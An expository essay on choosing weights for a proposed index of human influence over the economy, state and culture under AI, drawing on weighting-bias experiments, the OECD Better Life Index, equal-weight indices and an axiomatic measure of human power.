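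When a government requires an AI company to test its models before release, the base is the government's authority to make law, the means is the law, and the scope is the company's testing. If the law raises the probability that the company tests from 30% to 90%, the degree is 60 percentage points. The costs are those of enforcing the law and running the tests.

The plan starts with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Power runs in both directions between any two of them, so there are 12 relations to describe, and more if the experts split a group, for instance into large companies and start-ups. Kim and colleagues concluded from a first, qualitative look that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the sector is gaining power.

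Experts from all four groups would settle the rest. The organisers would recruit through their own contacts first, then look for the kinds of people they had missed. The first round would test whether the whole idea is sound. In later rounds, participants would answer specific questions, read a summary of how much support each idea had, and revise their answers until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters more than usual because the participants have power over one another. A representative of a small charity might not contradict a well-known professor or a large company in open discussion.

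The experts would have to settle seven matters: which groups to include, which dimensions of power to describe, which indicators to use, where to find data, whether the measures are comparable, who the audience is, and who should publish the results and how often. Weights would come up only afterwards, when the organisers work through the remaining steps of the OECD handbook and seek more expert advice "as appropriate".

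There may be a good reason to leave weights out. Kim and colleagues doubt that the dimensions of power can be compared. If one actor has more resources and another has better ways of using them, it isn't clear that either has more power. Their framework allows for adding up the dimensions but doesn't require it, and the planned output is a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each relation and a written report. Experts asked to set the weights might well decide against an overall score, which would leave nothing to weight.

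As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published scores or a final list of indicators for the index. Even a finished version would not measure gradual disempowerment directly, because the index defines power as a relation among human actors. If company executives and ministers both began approving whatever their AI systems proposed, the balance between companies and governments could stay the same while people in both lost influence.

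### Biases in the weights people give

Experiments show that the way an analyst presents indicators affects the weights people give them. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the same three objectives, broken down into three, four, five or six attributes. With every technique tested, people gave significantly more total weight to the parts the researchers had broken down further. An index maker who lists five economic indicators and two cultural ones could therefore expect a panel to favour the economy, even if nobody on it believes that the economy matters more.

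One explanation is that people start from an equal split and don't move far enough from it. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* uses this idea to build a model that can estimate and correct the bias. In a simplified version, an expert would, on full reflection, put 30% of the weight on the economy, but always stops halfway between the starting point and that view. If the analyst presents a flat list of three economic indicators, one for the state and one for culture, an equal split gives the economy 60%, so the expert ends at 45%. If the analyst asks about the three domains first, the starting point is 33.3% and the expert ends at 31.7%. The two answers differ by half as much as the two starting points, so the analyst can infer that the expert moved halfway and work back to 30%.

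Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the early experiments averaged weights over large groups, and that averages drift towards equal weights whatever individuals do, as in the table of three experts above. They used data from earlier experiments to show that averaging alone can produce different apparent biases. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias* partly answers the objection because it took two sets of weights from each person, one with a hierarchy and one without, and still found a bias that fits the explanation. Its subjects were employees of an electric utility weighting the environmental and economic effects of expanding the power system, so familiarity with the subject evidently doesn't prevent the bias. Even if averaging were the cause, an index maker would still face the problem, because the weights a panel publishes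 are usually averages.

People also pay too little attention to the range an indicator covers. A wider range makes each point stand for a bigger change, so the weight should grow with it. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found in experiments that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires.

In the earlier example, Society B moved from last place to first after the lower endpoint for labour's share dropped from 30% to zero. That change doubled the range from 30 to 60 percentage points, so the economy's weight should also have doubled relative to the other two, from a third to a half. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, A scores 70, C 69.5 and B 68.75, which is the original order. If an expert raises the economy's weight only halfway, to about 0.42, B stays in first place.

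### Swing weighting and direct trade-offs

Swing weighting is meant to make people think about the range of scores in each domain. An expert imagines a society that scores zero in every domain and chooses which domain to raise to 100 first. That improvement gets 100 points, and the expert rates the other improvements against it. Ratings of 100 for the state, 60 for the economy and 40 for culture add up to 200 and give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

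Swing weighting doesn't stop the drift towards an equal split. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan compared it with SMART, a similar method that starts from the least important attribute rather than the most important one. University students used both methods to choose a mode of transport. Their answers showed anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers, with both methods, though to different degrees. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the researchers knew the correct weights. With both methods, participants gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones.

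The trade-off procedure asks outright how much of one thing makes up for another, so it deals with the confusion between importance and trade-off rates. The expert compares two imaginary societies. One scores 100 for the economy and zero for the rest, while the other has some score for the state and zero for the rest. The expert raises the state score until the two societies seem to have equal human influence, say at 60. The same comparison for culture might end at 40. Then

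w(economy) = 0.6 × w(state)

w(culture) = 0.4 × w(state)

and, since the weights add up to one, they are again 0.5 for the state, 0.3 for the economy and 0.2 for culture.

Anchoring affects this method too. An expert who starts with a state score of zero and works upwards may stop too soon, at 50 and 30 instead of 60 and 40, which raises the state's weight to 0.56. Sun and colleagues tested this with 336 participants who chose between apartments with three attributes. The weights depended significantly on whether participants measured everything against the most important attribute or the least important one. Finding the weights that best fit both sets of comparisons reduced the bias. This best–worst version is probably the most promising way to question a panel, though choosing an apartment is a much more familiar task than comparing societies.

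The questions also assume that the trade-off between two domains doesn't depend on the third, which is doubtful for human influence. People who have lost their jobs to AI may have no power left except their votes, so losing control over the state would be worse for them than for people whose work the economy still needs. An expert who thinks so can't express it in a single set of weights. To answer the questions, experts must also imagine societies where people fully control one domain and have no influence on the other two, which Kulveit and colleagues would consider unstable at best.

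Index makers can instead ask experts to judge whole cases and infer the weights from their answers. In conjoint analysis, which market researchers use to find out what buyers value, experts would rank realistic societies by how much influence people have in each, and a statistical model would estimate the weights that best explain the rankings. Weber and colleagues found that splitting affected such overall judgments somewhat less than direct ratings, and the range experiments also found a smaller bias with a regression procedure than with direct ratios. The main obstacle is the number of answers the model needs. The OECD handbook warns that conjoint analysis requires a large sample of respondents, each of whom may have to give many preferences. Few people have studied influence over the economy, the state and culture closely enough to judge all three.

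## The case for letting the public or each reader set the weights

If weights are meant to reflect what matters to people, the obvious way to find them is to ask people. Experts know how institutions work, but they have no special knowledge of how much other people would mind losing their say over culture compared with losing their say over the state. Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting is also meant to reflect people's priorities, but it infers them from results. Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2017) point out in *Is the Grass Always Greener on the Other Side of the fence?* that this works only if each government is a "benevolent dictator" that gives citizens what they want. Asking citizens directly removes the need for that assumption. It also gives them a say in how their own influence is measured, which they would not have if a formula or a small panel decided which kinds of influence count.

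Letting each reader choose the weights goes further, because no one else's weights can then mislead the reader. A trade unionist could put most of the weight on the economy, a constitutional lawyer could put it on the state, and each would get a ranking that follows from their own view. Readers could also test how much a ranking depends on the weights. Anyone who spent a minute changing them would see Societies A and B swap places, which a single published ranking would not show.

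### The OECD Better Life Index

The best-known index with adjustable weights is the OECD's Better Life Index, which compares countries on 11 topics. OECD's *What's the Better Life Index?* answers the question of which country is number one with "That's up to you!" Three of the topics cover material conditions (income, jobs and housing), and the other eight are health, education, safety, the environment, community, work-life balance, life satisfaction and civic engagement. According to OECD Insights' *OECD launches Your Better Life Index* (2011), OECD secretary-general Angel Gurría launched the index in Paris on 24 May 2011 as a broader measure of wellbeing than GDP. It covered 34 countries at first. Well-formed data's *OECD Better Life Index* (2011), a blog post by the index's designer, explains that each country appears as a flower with one petal per topic. Longer petals mean higher scores,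 and the flower rises as the total does.

Users rate how important each topic is to them, and the website turns the ratings into weights:

weight of a topic = its rating / sum of all 11 ratings

In the original version, ratings ran from 0 to 5. If a user rated health and education 5 each and the other nine topics 3 each, the ratings would total 37, so health and education would each get a weight of 5/37, or 13.5%, and every other topic 8.1%. The website multiplies each topic's weight by the country's score on that topic and adds up the results. Each topic score is an equally weighted average of a few indicators on a min-max scale.

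The OECD updated the index in 2025 to match its revised framework for measuring wellbeing. The new version uses 24 headline indicators, and the OECD warns against comparing its results with those of earlier versions. The rating scale and the default rating for every topic also changed.

| | Earlier version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| Starting rating | 1 | 5 |
| Weight of each topic at the start | 9.1% | 9.1% |
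| Weight of one topic raised to the maximum, others untouched | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Both versions start with equal weights, but they respond differently when a user changes a rating. A user who raised only education to the maximum would have given it a third of the total weight in the earlier version, and gives it a sixth now. In an index of human influence, if a reader raised only the state's rating to the maximum, Society B would beat Society A by 19 points with the earlier settings and by 7.5 with the new ones. The designer therefore partly decides how much a reader's choice counts, even though the reader chooses freely.

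Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018) note in *What matters the most to people?* that users rate topics one at a time and may not realise that only the proportions between their ratings count. Someone who rates everything 5 gets the same index as someone who rates everything 1. A user who gives health 5 and everything else 4 may feel strongly about health, but it gets a weight of only 11.1%, two percentage points more than an equal share.

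### What users said matters to them

Users can submit their ratings to the OECD, and Balestra and colleagues analysed close to 130,000 sets from May 2011 to December 2017. Users in OECD countries gave health the most weight, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. They gave noticeably less to safety, the environment, housing, jobs, income and community, in that order, and the least to civic engagement.

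Men gave more weight to income than women did, and less to community and work-life balance. Health mattered most to users in Europe, and life satisfaction mattered most to users in North America. Users in the Asia-Pacific region gave unusual weight to safety and work-life balance, while users in South America gave it to education, jobs and civic engagement. These differences are small compared with what users had in common. An early analysis in Scientific American found similar priorities in countries with very different scores. For instance, Estonian and Japanese users gave safety more weight than users anywhere else, although Japan was the safest country in the OECD and Estonia was the third least safe.

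About 4,100 users also answered questions about their own lives. Balestra and colleagues found that, for nine of the 11 topics, users who were more satisfied with that part of their lives gave it more weight. They found no clear pattern for income and the environment. One might have expected people to give more weight to what they lacked.

### Why civic engagement came last

*Measuring well-being by a multidimensional spatial model in OECD Better Life Index* reports average ratings from 147,738 responses that Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues downloaded in December 2018. Civic engagement, the topic closest to human influence, had the lowest average, at 2.37 out of 5. Community was next lowest at 2.86, and health averaged 3.70. An index weighted by these averages would give civic engagement a weight of 6.7% and health 10.5%.

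When the index was new, the topic was called "governance", and it came last then too. Jerome Cukier, a data editor at the OECD, told Scientific American that not everyone understands the word, and that "democracy" might have scored better. The website was then only in English, which may have added to the problem. Nobody seems to have tried "democracy", but the OECD later renamed the topic "civic engagement", and it still came last. This is only weak evidence against Cukier's explanation, because the pooled data include ratings from the "governance" years and because "civic engagement" may make people think of volunteering or local committees.

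The question the OECD asks may matter more than the name. It asks people what makes for a better life, and most probably think of their own life first. A survey by the economist Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, which Balestra and colleagues summarise, asked Americans both about their own lives and about which of two policies they would vote for. Political rights stood out only in the policy questions. People may therefore care a good deal about who controls the government without thinking of it as part of their own wellbeing. They may also value control of the government mainly because it protects their health, schools and safety, which the Better Life Index lists separately.

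For these reasons, the ratings don't show that people would give the state a low weight in an index of human influence. In such an index, they would compare a say in government only with other kinds of influence, not with good health. But Cukier's point about wording would apply to all three domains. "Influence over culture" is at least as abstract as "governance", while most people have a view on "who decides what news and entertainment people see". An index maker could test the effect of wording by giving different versions to random halves of a sample. If culture got 15% of the weight with one wording and 35% with the other, neither figure would reliably measure what the public wants.

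The link with satisfaction is more worrying. The more satisfied users were with their own opportunities to take part in civic life, compared with the rest of their lives, the more weight they gave civic engagement, and this link was steeper than for any other topic. Users also gave civic engagement more weight in countries that scored well on it, whereas they gave income more weight in countries that scored badly on income. The effects are small, and the data can't show what causes them. People who care about politics may take part more and enjoy it. But if people stop valuing influence once they have lost it, the public's weights would fall along with the influence the index is supposed to measure. An index maker could guard against this by keeping the weights from an early survey, but the index would then ignore any genuine change of mind.

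### Self-selected users and private rankings

The users who submitted ratings were not typical of the population. Only 41% were women, 58% were under 35 and 10% were 55 or older. Balestra and colleagues assume that most were highly educated, but they couldn't check this for the full sample. They decided against correcting for age and sex because this could make the sample less representative in other ways. In a country where women are better educated than men, for example, giving women's answers more weight would increase the overrepresentation of educated people. Having so many young users probably lowered the weight of civic engagement a little, since users aged 55 or older gave it almost one percentage point more than users under 25.

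By the end of 2017 the website had received more than eight million visits, about 60 for every set of ratings shared. Some of the shared ratings may not reflect anyone's real views. Sharpe and Andrews (2012), in *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators*, note that people like to try out different settings, which then enter the database as if they were sincere. The website also can't detect whether two submissions come from the same person, which leaves it open to manipulation. That risk would be greater for an index of human influence, because a government with a poor score for the state could arrange thousands of submissions that put all the weight on the economy.

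Many readers never choose any weights. Peralta (2013), in *Three Years In A Row, Australia Named Happiest Place By OECD*, told readers of the American broadcaster NPR that the OECD had ranked Australia first and the United States sixth. The OECD says that it doesn't rank countries and that the starting weights don't represent its view. Peralta was presumably reporting the ranking that appears before a user changes the weights. Australia also comes first under equal weights in the later data that Greco and colleagues used. Reporters need a winner, so if an index maker declines to choose weights, the default weights may be treated as the official ones.

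The publishers of two adjustable tools on subjects closer to AI and influence accept this and publish a default ranking of their own. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares countries' activity in AI, and the Asia Power Index, from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, compares countries' power in Asia. Users can change the default weights in both. The Lowy Institute's defaults give economic and military capability 17.5% each and cultural influence 10%. A user who disagrees can raise the weight of culture, but journalists report the institute's ranking. Neither tool measures how much influence people keep as AI takes on more work.

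Without a shared result, an index is also less useful for policy. Suppose a parliament wants to know whether human influence has fallen since last year. If the economy score has dropped by ten points and the state score has risen by ten, members who put more weight on the economy will see a fall and those who put more weight on the state will see a rise, and both groups will be correct under their own weights. The Index of Economic Well-Being, which Sharpe developed with Lars Osberg of Dalhousie University, has an online weighting tool, but Sharpe and Osberg still publish results based on equal weights. Sharpe and Andrews argue that a summary index is desirable for policy, and that nobody can calculate one without an agreed way to set the weights.

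Readers who set all the weights can still be misled by other parts of the index. They don't choose the indicators or the endpoints, and those choices can also reverse a ranking. They also can't necessarily put any country they like at the top. *OECD's "Better life index"* (Kasparian and Rolland, 2012) examines this limit. Adjustable weights are therefore most useful as an addition to a published index, where they let readers see how much its ranking depends on the publisher's choices.

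### Asking people about trade-offs

Sharpe and Andrews consider a large, representative survey the best source for a single set of public weights. Such a survey avoids self-selection and lets the organisers ask about trade-offs directly. But it is expensive, and their research centre couldn't afford one for an index with only four components.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, show how the questions can work. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options, each combining several aspects of life. They used the choices to estimate each aspect's relative marginal utility, or how much people value a little more of it compared with a little more of something else. The estimates were high for family, health, security, values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction. The sample was not representative, but researchers could ask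 a representative sample the same kind of question.

In an index of human influence, each option could be a society with given scores for the three domains. A common statistical model assumes that the chance of someone choosing society P over society Q depends on the differences between their scores:

d = b1 × (difference in economy) + b2 × (difference in state) + b3 × (difference in culture)

chance of choosing P = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

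The analyst finds the values of b1, b2 and b3 that best fit people's choices. Suppose they are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02. If P is ten points better on the state and Q is ten points better on the economy, d is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and about 55% of people choose P. If Q is instead 20 points better on the economy, d is zero and people split evenly. Ten points on the state are therefore worth 20 on the economy. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

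Unlike ratings on a website, these weights come from trade-offs, so they match the way a weighted sum uses weights. But they hold only near the scores in the survey questions. One more point of control may matter much more to people who have almost lost control of their government than to people who firmly hold it. An index maker who wants to apply the weights to a steep decline should therefore include questions about societies with very low scores.

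Later work suggests that people can compare very different things in this way. AlphaGalileo's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* describes a survey in which Benjamin, Heffetz and three other economists asked 896 Americans to make trade-offs, such as between income and dignity or convenience and rights. In one comparison, respondents weighed being able to walk up a flight of stairs against knowing that their country upholds democratic norms. BFHU's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* reports that the answers showed consistent patterns, though even consistent answers to unfamiliar questions may depend on how the researchers asked them.

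In other surveys, people decide how to spend public money. Balestra and colleagues describe one in which readers of three Italian newspaper websites divided 100 points, standing for something like 100 million euros, among 11 areas of wellbeing. Health got the most, followed by education and training. Political orientation and level of education best explained how people divided the points. This is budget allocation with the public in place of experts, and here too the answers may reflect urgency more than importance.

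A survey on human influence would also have to make clear what people are choosing. If asked "Which society would you rather live in?", people might think about income and comfort, and many might pick a prosperous society where AI runs the economy. "In which society do people have more control?" is closer to what the index is supposed to measure. The index should use only answers to this second question, since the two could produce quite different weights.

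### Building an index from many people's weights

Greco and colleagues have also used a spatial model to turn the ratings of Better Life Index users into a single comparison of countries. They treat each user's ratings as that user's ideal mix of topics, convert each country's scores into ratings from 0 to 5, and measure how far the country's mix is from the user's. Norway was closest to the ideal of 13% or 19% of users, depending on the measure of distance, and Turkey was furthest from the ideal of more than a third. Countries that were further from users' ideals on average also tended to score worse on measures of democracy, which the researchers take as a sign that the method works.

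The method would be unsuitable for an index of human influence because it compares only proportions. A society with 20 points in every domain has the same mix as one with 80 in every domain, so people could lose three quarters of their influence without increasing the mismatch. The method is also based on a misreading of the ratings. A user who rates health 5 and income 3 thinks health matters more, but does not necessarily want a country's health score to be higher than its income score.

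Greco and colleagues (2017) use the ratings as ordinary weights without averaging them. They calculate a separate ranking for every user and report how often each country comes first, second, third and so on. Suppose 100 readers set weights for the three invented societies. Forty put half the weight on the economy, 35 put half on the state, and 25 weight the domains equally.

| | Comes first | Comes second | Comes third |
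|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| Society B | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Society C | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The table gives a shared result and still shows the disagreement. A majority puts A first, but a large minority puts it last, and everyone puts C in the middle. If such a table were published each year with the same group of readers, it would also show whether a change in a society's position is large enough to matter to most of those readers.

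Greco and colleagues calculated three versions of the Better Life Index. One applied every user's weights to every country, another applied only the weights of each country's own users to that country, and the third used a million random sets of weights. The three rankings were significantly correlated. Differences in priorities between countries could not make up for differences in how well the countries did.

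Using each country's own weights would be risky for an index of human influence, though it seems respectful because people in different societies may reasonably care about different things. Suppose people in Society B weighted the three domains equally at first, then grew used to AI running the economy and shifted their weights until half the total was on the state. B's score would rise from 58.3 to 62.5, although its people had gained no influence over anything.

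## The case for equal weights or weights derived from principles

Society B's people set the weights, so its score could rise when they changed their minds, even if they had gained no influence. A fixed public rule prevents this by giving every society the same weights every year. The simplest rule gives every domain the same weight. A more ambitious approach starts from principles about what it means for people to have power and works out mathematically which measures satisfy them. Supporters of both approaches hope that people who could never agree on a set of weights might still agree on a rule.

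### Why index makers choose equal weights

Equal weights are easy to understand. A reader can check Society A's score by adding 80, 40 and 60 and dividing by three. A government that dislikes its score can dispute the data, but it can't easily claim that somebody picked the weights to embarrass it.

The Index of Economic Well-Being first gave consumption 40% of the weight, wealth 10%, and equality and economic security 25% each. The first two weights reflected how much of their income societies consume and save. After critics objected that the index favoured material goods over sustainability, it was changed to equal weights. Sharpe and Andrews later built a reference ranking from many weighting schemes and found that the original weights came closer to it than equal weights did. They still recommended equal weights, because these had caused less controversy.

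They also cite Hagerty and Land, who showed that equal weights lead to the least disagreement when nobody has surveyed the weights people would choose. Equal weights are in the middle of the possible weightings, which limits how far they can be from any reader's view. For example, someone who cares only about culture would find it has 33% of the weight, compared with 25% in an index that put half on the economy and split the rest evenly. But this argument applies only when there is no survey. If a good survey found that most people would put half the weight on the state, using those weights would probably cause less disagreement.

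Another argument is that an index maker with no reason to count one domain more than another should treat them alike. But not knowing which domain matters more is different from knowing that they matter equally. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, makes the stronger claim that all 12 components of its Index of Economic Freedom are equally important for achieving the benefits of economic freedom, and therefore weights them equally. For human influence, some experts do have reasons to treat the domains differently. For example, someone who thinks that control of the security forces protects every other kind of influence has a reason to give the state more weight.

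The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave equal weights a more scientific defence in 1979. He reviewed attempts to predict outcomes, such as how well graduate students would do, from several measurements. Standardising the measurements and adding them up predicted the outcomes better than expert judges did, and often about as well as weights estimated by regression from a limited sample. Estimated weights partly fit chance patterns in the sample, a problem equal weights avoid. With equal weights, the analyst only needs to know which measurements to include and whether a high value is good or bad.

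This is encouraging for anyone building an index from a few dozen countries. But Dawes could compare each prediction with what happened, while an index of human influence has no agreed outcome to compare against, which was also the obstacle to regression. His findings therefore support equal weights for several imperfect measures of the same thing, but not for domains as different as culture and the state.

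### How the list of domains sets the weights

An index maker can't apply equal weights without first deciding what counts as one domain, and that decision can change the ranking even when the measurements stay the same. Suppose the index maker splits the state into courts and legislature, and in each society both get the score that the state had before. Each of the four domains now gets 25%, so the state's share grows from a third to a half. Society B rises from last place (58.3) to first (62.5), while A drops from first to last. If the index maker instead splits the economy in the same way, into work and spending, A beats B by ten points.

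Experts also give more weight to whatever an analyst breaks down further, but careful questioning can reduce that bias. With equal weights there is nothing to correct, because the effect follows from the rule itself. A defender could say that the domains should come from a theory, such as Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy, the state and culture as three systems. That would stop people from inventing new domains to suit themselves. But the three systems are a way to explain how people lose influence, and nothing in the explanation implies that each system contains a third of it. (Equal stated weights may also have unequal effects if one domain's scores vary more than the others'.)

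Two indices of economic freedom show how much equal weighting can differ from one index to another. The economist Milton Friedman helped to start the Economic Freedom of the World index, which grew out of six conferences between the late 1980s and 1994. In *What Have We Learned from the Measurement of Economic Freedom?*, Gwartney and Lawson recall that he and Rose Friedman wanted a scientific instrument that even opponents would use. The first version had 17 components that were easy to quantify, such as government spending as a share of GDP. These left out important parts of law and regulation, so between 1997 and 2000 the makers added components whose scores, but not weights, came from surveys.

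By the time of *Economic Freedom of the World, 2002* (2004), the index had 21 components in five areas: size of government, legal structure and property rights, sound money, international trade, and regulation. Its makers average the components within each area and then average the areas, so each area gets 20%. The Heritage Foundation averages its 12 components directly. One of them, monetary freedom, is similar to sound money but gets only 8.3%. Both indices use equal weights to measure economic freedom, yet monetary policy counts more than twice as much in the first as in the second.

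*Economic Freedom of the World in 2011* (Fraser Institute, 2013) says that the index's makers never use their own value judgments to alter the data or any country's rating. This may be true of each rating, but the choice of areas still affects all of them. Regulation of credit, labour and business forms a single area. If each of the three were a separate area, regulation would get 3/7 of the weight instead of 1/5. Someone who thinks that public services make people freer could also object to the direction of the first area, where lower taxes and spending raise a country's score, and no weight above zero would satisfy them.

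Equal weights can also give quite different results from other public rules. *The index of economic freedom* (2021) applied principal component analysis and benefit-of-the-doubt weighting to the Heritage Foundation's index. The two methods gave similar results, which differed "dramatically" from those under equal weights.

### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index is closer to a measure of human influence, because it asks people directly about the decisions they can make. The United States government commissioned it to track the effects of Feed the Future, its food security programme. Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2013), in *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, describe how researchers piloted it in Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda in 2011, interviewing a woman and a man from the same household where both were present.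 It has five domains:

- decisions about agricultural production;
- access to productive resources, such as land and credit, and power over them;
- control over the use of income;
- leadership in the community;
- use of time.

Each domain gets 20% of the weight, split equally among its indicators. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), which helped develop the index, lists ten indicators. Control of income has one, weighted at 20%. Resources has three, at 6.7% each, and the other domains have two each, at 10% per indicator. Each indicator has a threshold for an adequate answer. A woman counts as empowered if her adequate indicators add up to at least 80% of the total weight.

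A newer version of the index, for evaluating individual projects, gives all indicators the same weight regardless of domain. The table applies both rules to the original ten indicators for two hypothetical women.

| | Equal domains | Equal indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Woman who lacks control of income and ownership of assets | 73%, not empowered | 80%, **empowered** |
| Woman who lacks all three resource indicators | 80%, **empowered** | 70%, not empowered |

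The two rules give opposite results for both women, although each rule is a reasonable way to treat things equally.

A region's first score is the share of women who are empowered plus the partial achievements of the rest. If 40% are empowered and the others have adequate achievements in 60% of the weighted indicators on average, the score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.76. A second score measures parity between women and men in the same household. The final index gives 90% of the weight to the first score and 10% to the second, so the makers did not apply equal weights throughout. With a parity score of 0.90, the region's index would be 0.774.

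An index of human influence could borrow much of this method. Researchers could ask a judge whether she can reject an AI system's recommendation without having to justify it, and set a threshold for an adequate answer. Because the thresholds apply to individuals, one person's high influence can't offset another's lack of it. Researchers could also adapt the parity score to compare people with the AI systems they work with.

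Even when the weights are equal, someone has to choose the domains. For this index, the United States Agency for International Development defined the five domains before the researchers wrote the survey questions. In later interviews, women in Guatemala mostly described empowerment as making decisions and being equal to men, while women in Uganda spoke of independence. In Bangladesh, people tended to associate it with money and the whole family's success. Alkire and colleagues note that focusing on individual choice can be too narrow where people value community. Giving each domain 20% doesn't resolve these differences, since the women might have chosen other domains.

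### Deriving a measure of power from axioms

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) is the most developed attempt to derive a measure of human power from principles. Heitzig and Potham want to give AI systems the goal of preserving and increasing human power, which requires a formula for it. They state axioms, which are conditions a good measure should meet, and prove which formulas satisfy them. In principle, an index maker could use the same formula to compare societies. The formula has no separate domains for the economy, the state and culture, so it needs no weights for them.

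A goal, in this approach, is any condition that a person might want the world to meet. The measure ignores what people currently want and considers everything they might want. For each goal, C is roughly the probability that the person will attain it, reduced if this takes a long time. C depends on how the person, other people and the AI system are likely to behave. A person's power is then

I = log2 (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

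where ζ (zeta) is greater than one. Someone who can choose freely among eight goals, and be sure of attaining whichever one they choose, has log2 8 = 3 bits of power. Each doubling of the number of goals adds one bit.

The main axioms behind this formula are, in words:

- only how attainable the goals are matters, not what they are;
- a goal that the person can never attain adds nothing;
- making an attainable goal more certain is worth more than the same increase for a less attainable one;
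- delaying everything equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power;
- if a person acts in two unconnected situations, the power in each adds up.

The last axiom is the reason for the logarithm. Four options in one situation (2 bits) and eight in another (3 bits) make 32 combinations, and log2 32 is 5 bits. The third axiom is the reason ζ must be greater than one. If a person can choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin has its own two outcomes, there are four possible outcomes, and the person can give any of them a probability of one half. With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits. If the person could choose between two certain outcomes instead, the sum would be 2, or one bit.

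Further axioms fix how to combine the power of different people. It doesn't matter who has the power, and more power for anyone raises the total. Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing, because the measure is meant to focus on people who lack power. Moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their positions, raises the total. Together with a few technical conditions, these lead to

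P = −log2 (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

where ξ (xi) is greater than zero. The higher it is, the more the result depends on the people with the least power.

### How much inequality matters

In an equal pair of people, each person has 3 bits of power, which means a free choice among eight goals. In an unequal pair, one person has 6 bits (64 goals) and the other has 1 bit (two goals). With ξ = 1, the equal pair's aggregate power is −log2 (1/8 + 1/8) = 2, and the unequal pair's is −log2 (1/64 + 1/2), or about 0.96. A low enough value of ξ ranks the unequal pair higher.

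| | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pair (3 and 3 bits) | −0.70 | **2.00** |
| Unequal pair (6 and 1 bits) | **−0.67** | 0.96 |

The ranking of the two pairs reverses at a ξ of about 0.24. The axioms allow any value above zero, so they permit both rankings. The axiom about moving power from stronger to weaker people doesn't determine which pair ranks higher, because the unequal pair has seven bits in total and the equal pair only six. If the unequal pair had 5 bits and 1 bit, the equal pair would rank higher at every permitted value.

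An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), restricts ξ to 1 or more to protect a person's "last" bit of power. That restriction would exclude 0.1 and make the equal pair the winner. But it is a further choice about how much to protect the weakest, and the 2026 axioms don't require it.

The 2026 paper gives a formula for how strong this protection is. Suppose one person falls from 1 bit to zero, while k other people, who also start with 1 bit each, gain any amount of power. If k is no more than 2^ξ − 1, their gains can never make up for the loss. With ξ = 1, this protects the person against the gains of one other. Protection against the gains of 1,000 others takes a ξ of about 10, and against those of a million others about 20. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that so much aversion to inequality may seem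 extreme, and suggest defending it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. Whoever sets ξ therefore decides how many people's gains can outweigh one person's loss. The full measure, which also covers future years and uncertainty, has six such parameters.

The formula would also need changes before anyone could use it to compare countries. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate power of 2, but four such people have only 1, because each extra person adds to the sum inside the logarithm. A large country would therefore score lower than a small one whose citizens were equally powerful. Averaging over the population would solve this but break the axiom that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics when the measure covers very large groups. They have not yet shown how to estimate it outside small models,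 but plan to in later work.

### Goals as hidden weights

All goals count equally in this measure, which is itself a debatable principle. Anyone who accepts it must still decide what counts as one goal. Suppose a person can attain four economic goals, two political ones and two cultural ones, which gives 3 bits. If the modeller describes culture in more detail, the two cultural goals might become ten, such as choosing what music to hear or which language to teach one's children. The person would then be able to attain 16 goals, which gives 4 bits.

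| | Two cultural goals | Ten cultural goals |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the start | 3.00 bits | 4.00 bits |
| Loss if all economic goals become unattainable | **1.00 bit** | 0.42 bits |
| Loss if all cultural goals become unattainable | 0.42 bits | **1.42 bits** |

Losing the economy is worse than losing culture with the shorter list, but the longer list reverses that order. Splitting the state into courts and legislature creates the same problem, but readers would be less likely to notice it in a long list of goals than in a table of three domains. The axioms require the goals to cover every possible state of the world, but they don't fix how finely to divide them. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient choice of goals or level of detail could lead to "wishful thinking". Their alternative version has no separate list of goals, but it still needs a model of the world, and someone has to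 decide how detailed that model is.

They also suggest that an AI system could learn what people want and replace the plain sum with an average that gives more weight to likelier goals. This requires a prior over goals, which assigns each goal a probability before one knows which goals a person has. A prior works much like a set of weights. If one society lets people attain only their economic goals and another only their political ones, the first scores higher under a prior of 60% on economic goals, and the second scores higher if that prior is 40%. Learning the prior from people's behaviour could bring back a problem with public weights. If people stopped wanting a say in politics after losing it, the measure would give that loss less weight.

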